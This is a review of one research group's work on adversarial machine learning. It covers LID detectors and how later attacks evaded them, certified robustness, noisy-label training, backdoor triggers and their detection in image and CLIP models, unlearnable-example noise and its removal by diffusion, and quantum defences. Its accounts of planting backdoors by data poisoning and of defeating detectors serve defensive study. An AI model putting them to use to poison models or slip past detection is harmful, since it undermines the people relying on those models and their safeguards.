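| Optimisation | Search for a very small change that works | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A detector trained only on the simplest attack, fast gradient, still scored between 0.82 and 0.93 on the other four. Ma and colleagues also tried an attack designed to lower the LID while fooling the network, but it failed every time against the full detector. They presented LID mainly as a way to characterise adversarial examples, and left attacks with different levels of confidence to future work.

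Such attacks defeated the detector within weeks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested it on adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence. These got past the detector even though the attack was not designed to evade it. Changing each pixel by at most 1.5 per cent of its range cut the network's accuracy to 2 per cent. The detector passed 97 per cent of the altered images as normal, compared with 98 per cent of unaltered ones.

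Athalye and his co-authors also explained why the earlier attempt to evade the detector had failed. It followed the gradient, the direction in which a small change helps most. But an image's nearest neighbours change as the attack alters it, so the gradient was a poor guide to lowering the image's LID. The attempt failed because its search was weak, so the failure was little evidence of the detector's strength.

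In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) also found that LID was ineffective when the attacker created adversarial examples on one network and used them against another. High LID therefore seems to be a by-product of some attacks rather than a property of all adversarial examples.

Theoretical work published three years later fits this reading. In *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) proved upper and lower bounds on the LID of an altered point and showed that the lower bound rises with the size of the change. This helps to explain why LID often detects attacks, but it does not guarantee that a very small change will raise LID enough to be detected. LID is probably better suited to detecting poisoned training data, which an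 attacker may alter much more heavily.

### What a certificate guarantees

Testing a detector shows only how well it handles the attacks that someone has tried, whereas a certificate guarantees that no attack below a given size can succeed on a particular input, whatever the method.

Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain a certificate. The model labels many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, above one half, then no change to the input shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed length is about 1.16. For an image of 3,072 numbers, an attacker could shift every number by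 about 2 per cent of its range without changing the label.

Cullen, Liu, Rubinstein and Erfani have worked on certificates of this kind and on certificates against poisoning, which guarantee that an answer will stay the same if an attacker tampers with up to a given number of training examples. A certificate of either kind guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. It also does not cover larger changes, such as a bright sticker on a road sign, even when a person would hardly notice them. The noise that makes the guarantee possible usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

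### Learning from wrong labels

Training data can contain errors even without an attacker, because the people who label them make mistakes. A large network can memorise those mistakes and then do worse on new data. In *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), again with Erfani, Houle and Bailey, used LID to detect when the network starts memorising them.

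The researchers trained one network on correct labels and another on labels that were 40 per cent wrong. With correct labels, the average LID of the network's internal representations fell during training and then levelled off. With wrong labels, it fell at first and later rose, while accuracy on test images climbed and then dropped. The researchers proposed that a network first learns the simple patterns that most examples share. To memorise a picture of a dog labelled "cat", it must then move that picture among the cats, where it does not fit, so the surrounding space needs extra dimensions.

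Their method monitors LID during training and changes the loss once LID starts to rise, so that the network relies less on the supplied labels and more on its own predictions. The method needs no separate set of verified labels, but it depends on detecting the turning point correctly, and the network's predictions can also be wrong.

Two years later, several of the same researchers dropped the monitoring and changed the loss from the start. In *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) divided the loss for the given label by the sum of the losses for all K possible labels:

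L_norm = L(f(x), y) / Σⱼ L(f(x), j)

For any input, the normalised losses for the K labels now add up to 1. Suppose that a share η of the labels is wrong and that the errors fall evenly on the other labels. If L is the normalised loss for the true label, the other losses add up to 1 − L, and the expected loss on noisy data is

(1 − η)L + η(1 − L)/(K − 1) = [1 − ηK/(K − 1)]L + η/(K − 1)

With ten classes and 60 per cent wrong labels, this comes to L/3 + 0.067. The wrong labels shrink the loss and add a constant, but the same network still minimises it. The result holds as long as the bracket is positive, which for ten classes means fewer than 90 per cent wrong labels. If some mistakes are more common than others, for example because people often confuse cats with dogs, the proof needs stricter conditions, including a classifier that fits the correct labels perfectly.

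The proof identifies the best possible network but does not show that training will find it. When 60 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, were wrong, normalised losses gave lower accuracy than ordinary ones because the networks learned too little. The researchers therefore combined a robust "active" loss, which only raises the probability of the given label, with a robust "passive" loss, which also lowers the probabilities of other labels. They reported that the combination beat earlier methods by large margins, especially when 60 or 80 per cent of the labels were wrong.

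*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) treats the 2020 work as its closest predecessor but replaces the division with a subtraction. It splits any loss into a part that is robust to wrong labels and a part that does not depend on the label, so the robust part can be used alone.

### Finding a backdoor in an image

Wrong labels are usually accidental, but an attacker can use them to plant a backdoor, for example by adding a small checkerboard to some training images and labelling them all "airplane". In *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023), Huang, Ma, Erfani and Bailey looked for such images by finding the smallest part of each training image that the network needs to produce the same output.

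Their method learns a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Where the mask is 1 the pixel stays, and where it is 0 random colour replaces it. If x′ is the masked image, the method minimises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β·TV(m)

The first term keeps the network's output on x′ close to its output on x. The second keeps the mask small, and the third, the total variation, keeps it smooth. The constants α and β set the balance between the three.

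The mask for an ordinary picture of an aeroplane has to keep enough of the wings and body for the network to recognise it, but the mask for a picture with a trigger needs to keep only a fragment. The researchers found that these fragments were unusually small across many types of attack, even when the trigger covered much of the image, so they could flag and remove training images with very small masks.

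A small mask is evidence of a shortcut, but the shortcut may be harmless. For example, a network that recognises boats by a patch of water might also need only a small part of the picture. The method also takes time on a large data set because it solves a separate optimisation problem for each image. It worked less well on models that learn from both images and text than on ordinary image classifiers.

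### Image-text models, language models and robots

CLIP models learn to match images with captions, usually from huge collections that nobody has checked by hand. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a CLIP model by poisoning 0.01 per cent of its training data, or 300 pairs out of 3 million. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found that detectors built for ordinary classifiers could fail on such data. Older, general-purpose methods could outperform these detectors, including the 2023 masking method.

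One of these older methods measures the distance to a point's k-th nearest neighbour, and another is the isolation forest, which OIL-AD also uses. They work because poisoned pairs have much sparser surroundings than normal pairs in the model's internal representation. The 2018 detector uses a similar idea, but here the attacker has to plant examples in the training data and cannot adjust each one against the finished model. An attacker who knew about the detector might still try to make the poisoned pairs blend in with normal pairs.

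This defence requires access to the training data, which people who download a finished model seldom have. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) instead checks the model itself, by trying to reconstruct a trigger. It is designed for CLIP models that a third party has adapted to a new task. CLIP is also vulnerable to adversarial examples, and Salvatore and colleagues found that its categories are as high-dimensional as those of ordinary classifiers. The set of images that CLIP matched strongly with a phrase had more than 135,000 dimensions, out of a possible 150,528, and the result was about the same for gibberish as for a meaningful phrase.

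Erfani's work on backdoors now extends to language models, on which she, Keenan and Leckie tested their 2026 detector of unusual internal processes. She also co-wrote, with 37 others, *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of risks, attacks and defences for embodied AI, meaning systems such as robots that act in the physical world. In these systems, a mistaken label can lead to a dangerous movement. Huang, Ma and Bailey are co-authors too, but the largest group comes from Fudan University in Shanghai, so the survey is better evidence of her group's continuing collaboration with Ma than of a new direction in her own research.

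## Public arguments: control of personal data, quantum defences and trust in AI

Erfani has argued in public that people could protect themselves with data poisoning, which is usually used to attack models. In *Blocking AI to keep your personal data your own*, Erfani (2021) objected that developers train facial recognition systems on photographs from social media without people's consent. She argued that people have a "digital right" to control their data, just as they can protect their houses. She proposed adding noise to photographs that would be too faint for a person to notice but would make the photographs useless for training AI.

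The moral claim does not depend on the technical one, since people could have a right to control their photographs even if adding noise to the images could not enforce it. Erfani's only argument for the right is the comparison with a house. That comparison fits less well when a photograph shows several people or was taken by a stranger, because it is then less clear whose wishes should count. She did not discuss laws, and said that her research explored only the technical side.

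### How the noise works

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced the method, with Erfani as third author. Whereas an adversarial example raises a model's loss, Huang and his co-authors looked for noise that lowers it, by solving this problem:

min over θ of E[ min over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is a photograph, y its label and δ the noise. The owner of the photographs uses a stand-in network f with weights θ, and E is the average over all the photographs. In the experiments, ε limited how far any one number in the image could change. The inner minimisation finds the noise and the outer one trains the network, in alternation:

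1. The owner trains the stand-in network for a few steps on the altered photographs.
2. An algorithm shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, trims any change larger than ε, and repeats this several times.
3. The two steps alternate until the network makes very few errors. The owner then publishes the altered photographs.

A simplified example shows why faint noise is enough to keep a model from learning much from a photograph. Suppose a model multiplies each of the photograph's 3,072 numbers by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results to get a score s for the right label. Its loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). If s is 0, the model gives two labels equal probability and the loss is 0.69. Shifting every number by 8/255 of its range, about 3 per cent, in the direction that raises the score adds 0.1 × 3,072 × 8/255, or about 9.6, to s and reduces the loss to about 0.00007.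 The photograph's effect on the weights during training is proportional to 1/(1 + eˢ), which falls from 0.5 to about 0.00007, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

This is what Erfani meant when she called neural networks "lazy learners" that ignore examples they can already handle. It is only part of the explanation, because the noise can also be the same for every photograph in a class, and the network then learns to recognise the noise instead of the cat or the ship. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) noted in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that existing methods still relied mainly on trial and error.

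The table shows a standard network's percentage accuracy on ordinary test photographs before and after the researchers added noise to all its training data.

| Data set | Guessing | Separate noise for each photograph | Same noise for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | about 10 | 96.0 → 8.2 | 96.0 → 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.8 → 19.9 | 95.0 → 16.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 71.0 → 14.8 | 70.5 → 4.0 |
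| ImageNet (100 classes) | 1 | 60.4 → 12.2 | 76.5 → 2.7 |

The noise also worked against networks designed differently from the stand-in. This matters because the owner of a photograph cannot know who will train a network on it or how.

### What the noise protects

These results depended on altering every training photograph. When 80 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images contained the noise, the network still reached 86.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.3 per cent when it trained only on the clean 20 per cent. The protected images improved accuracy only slightly, but the developer still got a good model.

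One person can still benefit by protecting all of their own photographs. Huang and colleagues added noise to the photographs of 50 of the more than 10,500 people in a collection. A model trained on the collection recognised new, unaltered photographs of those 50 only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for everyone else.

Erfani's main example was a system that trains on someone's protected photographs and then fails to recognise them in CCTV footage. The experiment supports her if the system matches each face to one of the people in its training data. A verification model, which judges whether two photographs show the same person, would still expose many of the 50 people. Such a model learned to compare faces by training on everyone else's photographs and still performed well on the protected people. It failed only when the whole training set carried noise, which cut its AUC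 from 0.998 to 0.532. A single unprotected photograph, perhaps one posted by a friend, might therefore be enough to identify someone on CCTV.

Erfani also suggested that companies could release protected data "without worrying" that others would train on it. But her own paper had already shown that adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples, could reach 79 per cent accuracy on fully protected CIFAR-10. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) addresses this by adding a third level to the optimisation, so that the noise keeps the loss low even when the trainer tries to raise it.

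### How her own group removed it

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, showed that a diffusion model could remove both the original noise and the repaired version. A diffusion model is a network that learns to produce realistic images by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time. Their method first adds random noise to a protected photograph x:

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · (random noise)

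The diffusion model then removes the random noise and most of the protective noise with it. If α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the random noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the largest change the protection makes to a pixel. The subject of the photograph is still recognisable at that noise level.

The researchers compared this with simpler ways of cleaning the photographs. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network trained on clean data reached 94.5 per cent.

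| Protective noise | No cleaning | Greyscale | JPEG compression | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising (Huang and colleagues) | 24.9 | 92.1 | 84.7 | 91.0 |
| Robust error-minimising | 20.5 | 75.8 | 83.7 | 88.5 |
| Targeted adversarial | 7.9 | 9.6 | 83.4 | 90.7 |
| Shortcut | 10.8 | 57.1 | 69.0 | 85.7 |
| Autoregressive | 12.1 | 35.9 | 85.0 | 91.6 |

Turning the photographs grey worked slightly better than the diffusion model against the noise that Erfani had described to the public, but diffusion was more reliable across the different kinds of noise. Diffusion also did not need a model trained on matching data, since accuracy on the error-minimising noise was still 90.2 per cent with a model trained on a different collection.

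Dolatabadi and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 50 protected faces, using a diffusion model trained on photographs of other celebrities. Recognition recovered for every kind of noise except shortcut noise, which left visible patches on the faces. They concluded that invisible noise probably cannot protect a photograph. They supported this with a theorem that removing larger protective noise requires more random noise, and that too much random noise destroys the picture. So an owner who wants stronger protection must accept more visible damage.

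The theorem limits how far a cleaned photograph can be from the original. It does not prove that all faint noise must fail, and nobody had yet designed noise to survive this kind of cleaning. But nobody can add better noise to a photograph that others have already copied, so the original protection has to withstand every method invented later.

### Guarantees since 2025

Later researchers tried to prove that protection would hold. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) described another weakness: someone with 5 to 10 per cent of the clean data can restore a network's accuracy by slightly adjusting its weights. To address this, they developed a certificate that applies to networks whose weights are close to those of a network trained on the protected data. With high probability, it gives a valid upper limit on the accuracy that a chosen share of these networks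 can reach. The guarantee does not cover networks with very different weights, and the researchers named wider coverage as a goal for future work.

In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to make the photographs themselves ambiguous. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier. If 70 per cent of the images that look a certain way are cats and 30 per cent are dogs, even that classifier will be wrong about 30 per cent of them. The method alters each image, by no more than a set amount, so that it falls where the classes overlap more.

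Zhang and colleagues proved that, if the steps are small enough, their estimate of the Bayes error will not fall below its starting value. This guarantee is weak because the estimate might not rise at all. It also applies to the altered photographs, while the owner wants the model to fail on ordinary ones. Their experiment is more impressive. When half of CIFAR-10 carried the new noise, accuracy was 69.7 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent for older noise. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.2 per cent, so a developer who could identify the altered half would do better to discard it.

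Neither guarantee covers a developer who cleans the photographs before training. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of such protections, lists many newer variants, including one for faces and one for models that learn from images and text together. It also lists a 2026 paper on the vulnerability of unlearnable examples to pretraining, in which a network learns from other data first.

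### Quantum models as a defence

Erfani's second public proposal aimed to protect AI models rather than photographs. West and Erfani (2023), in *Using quantum computing to protect AI from attack*, suggested that quantum machine learning might resist adversarial examples made on ordinary ("classical") computers. They reasoned that an attacker has to find and exploit the features a model relies on. If a quantum model relies on features that classical computers cannot calculate, an attacker with only classical computers cannot find them.

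The evidence came from *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* (West, Erfani and colleagues, 2022). A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and describing the state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers. Ten qubits can therefore hold the 784 pixels of a small grey image, and twelve can hold the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image. The quantum models passed each image through 200 or more layers of adjustable operations, and a final measurement gave the label. The tasks were recognising digits and types of clothing, telling ships from trucks, and detecting whether a person had black hair.

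Images altered to fool one classical network usually fooled another, but the quantum models still classified many of them correctly. Attacks designed for a quantum model fooled both quantum and classical models. Changes aimed at classical networks looked like meaningless static, while those aimed at quantum models added sleeves to a T-shirt or filled the gap between trouser legs. West and his co-authors inferred that the quantum models had learned features closer to those that people use.

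However, the researchers simulated the whole experiment on classical computers, including the attacks on the quantum models. Anyone with similar computers could do the same, so the features of these models were not hidden from a classical attacker. The experiment showed that attacks built for one type of model may transfer badly to another. The stronger argument applies only to quantum models too large to simulate, which the benchmark could not test.

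West and Erfani also proposed running a classical and a quantum model side by side and treating any disagreement as a sign of attack. In a test on 1,000 altered and 1,000 clean images of clothing, one such pair caught 736 attacks and raised 227 false alarms. At those rates, if one image in a thousand were an attack, the pair would raise about 300 false alarms for every attack it caught. West and colleagues presented the detector only as a concept and said it would need quantum models with almost perfect accuracy on clean images.

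They also acknowledged that their simulations assumed no noise and that each model needed thousands of operations, more than existing quantum computers could carry out reliably. When they simulated amplitude damping, a common type of hardware error, accuracy fell severely. They hoped that machines with 4,000 qubits, which they expected in 2025, might run such models with error correction.

Muhammad Usman, a co-author of the benchmark, leads quantum research at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Usman (2026) described quantum models as extremely robust against attacks that easily fool conventional ones, but acknowledged that quantum computers were still small and noisy and that most of the research was theoretical or simulated.

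Early experiments on real machines suggest that quantum models need their own defences. *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) describes such models, like classical ones, as "intrinsically vulnerable" to adversarial attacks. In *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, Guan and Ying (2026) reviewed tests on a 20-qubit processor and a way to calculate, from a model's measurements, how large a disturbance it can safely withstand. These findings are compatible with Usman's, because his concerned attacks that fool conventional models, and an attacker can also target the quantum model directly. Trend and Usman (2023) had warned that quantum computers could themselves produce very powerful attacks.

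### Safety, trust and adoption

Erfani has used her award statements to explain more broadly why this research matters. In 2024 she told Campbell that she wanted to build trust in AI among the public, policymakers and others with a stake in it. She said people who "feel assured" that developers are acting responsibly are more likely to adopt the technology. When she won her 2025 award, she told ADM+S that she wanted her research to keep protecting communities.

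She appears to use "safety" to mean that a system works reliably, that people can understand its decisions, and that it resists attack. The fullest definitions come from the institutions that honoured her. ADM+S emphasised reliability and transparency, while AIPS added resilience in unfamiliar situations and guardrails built into the design of models.

Reassurance plausibly encourages adoption, but Erfani offered no data, and people can feel assured about something that does not work. Her own group later showed that anyone who relied on error-minimising noise in 2021 would have been wrong to feel safe. Rigorous testing will also sometimes show that a system is not ready, in which case assurance should reduce adoption.

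Safety in this sense is about whether a system does its job properly. It doesn't cover which jobs AI should do or what might happen if a very capable system pursued the wrong goal. In her award statements, she takes no position on regulation or catastrophic risk.

Erfani once wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with human-like intelligence. In *Toward the Starting Line*, Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017) argued that AGI research had not reached the starting line, because nobody could define the goal mathematically and existing methods fell too far short of human flexibility. They argued that steady progress in mainstream AI would not be enough without a conceptual leap, which they looked for in control theory, biology, and a combination of neural networks with symbolic logic. They considered the question of whether AGI was possible at all "wide open".

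They wrote that "there is no need to panic when it comes to AGI progress". They said recent claims that thinking machines would soon take over the world had become a "borderline scare campaign", citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

Alpcan and colleagues were reassuring because AGI seemed far away, but they did not argue that it would be safe once it arrived. AGI is much closer now. Language models, which grew out of the deep learning research they considered insufficient, do skilled work in many fields. They also listed computer security among the problems that might require human-like intelligence, since people can always misuse a tool that has no awareness of what it is doing. The paper is a joint statement from 2017, so it is not good evidence of what Erfani thinks about advanced AI today.
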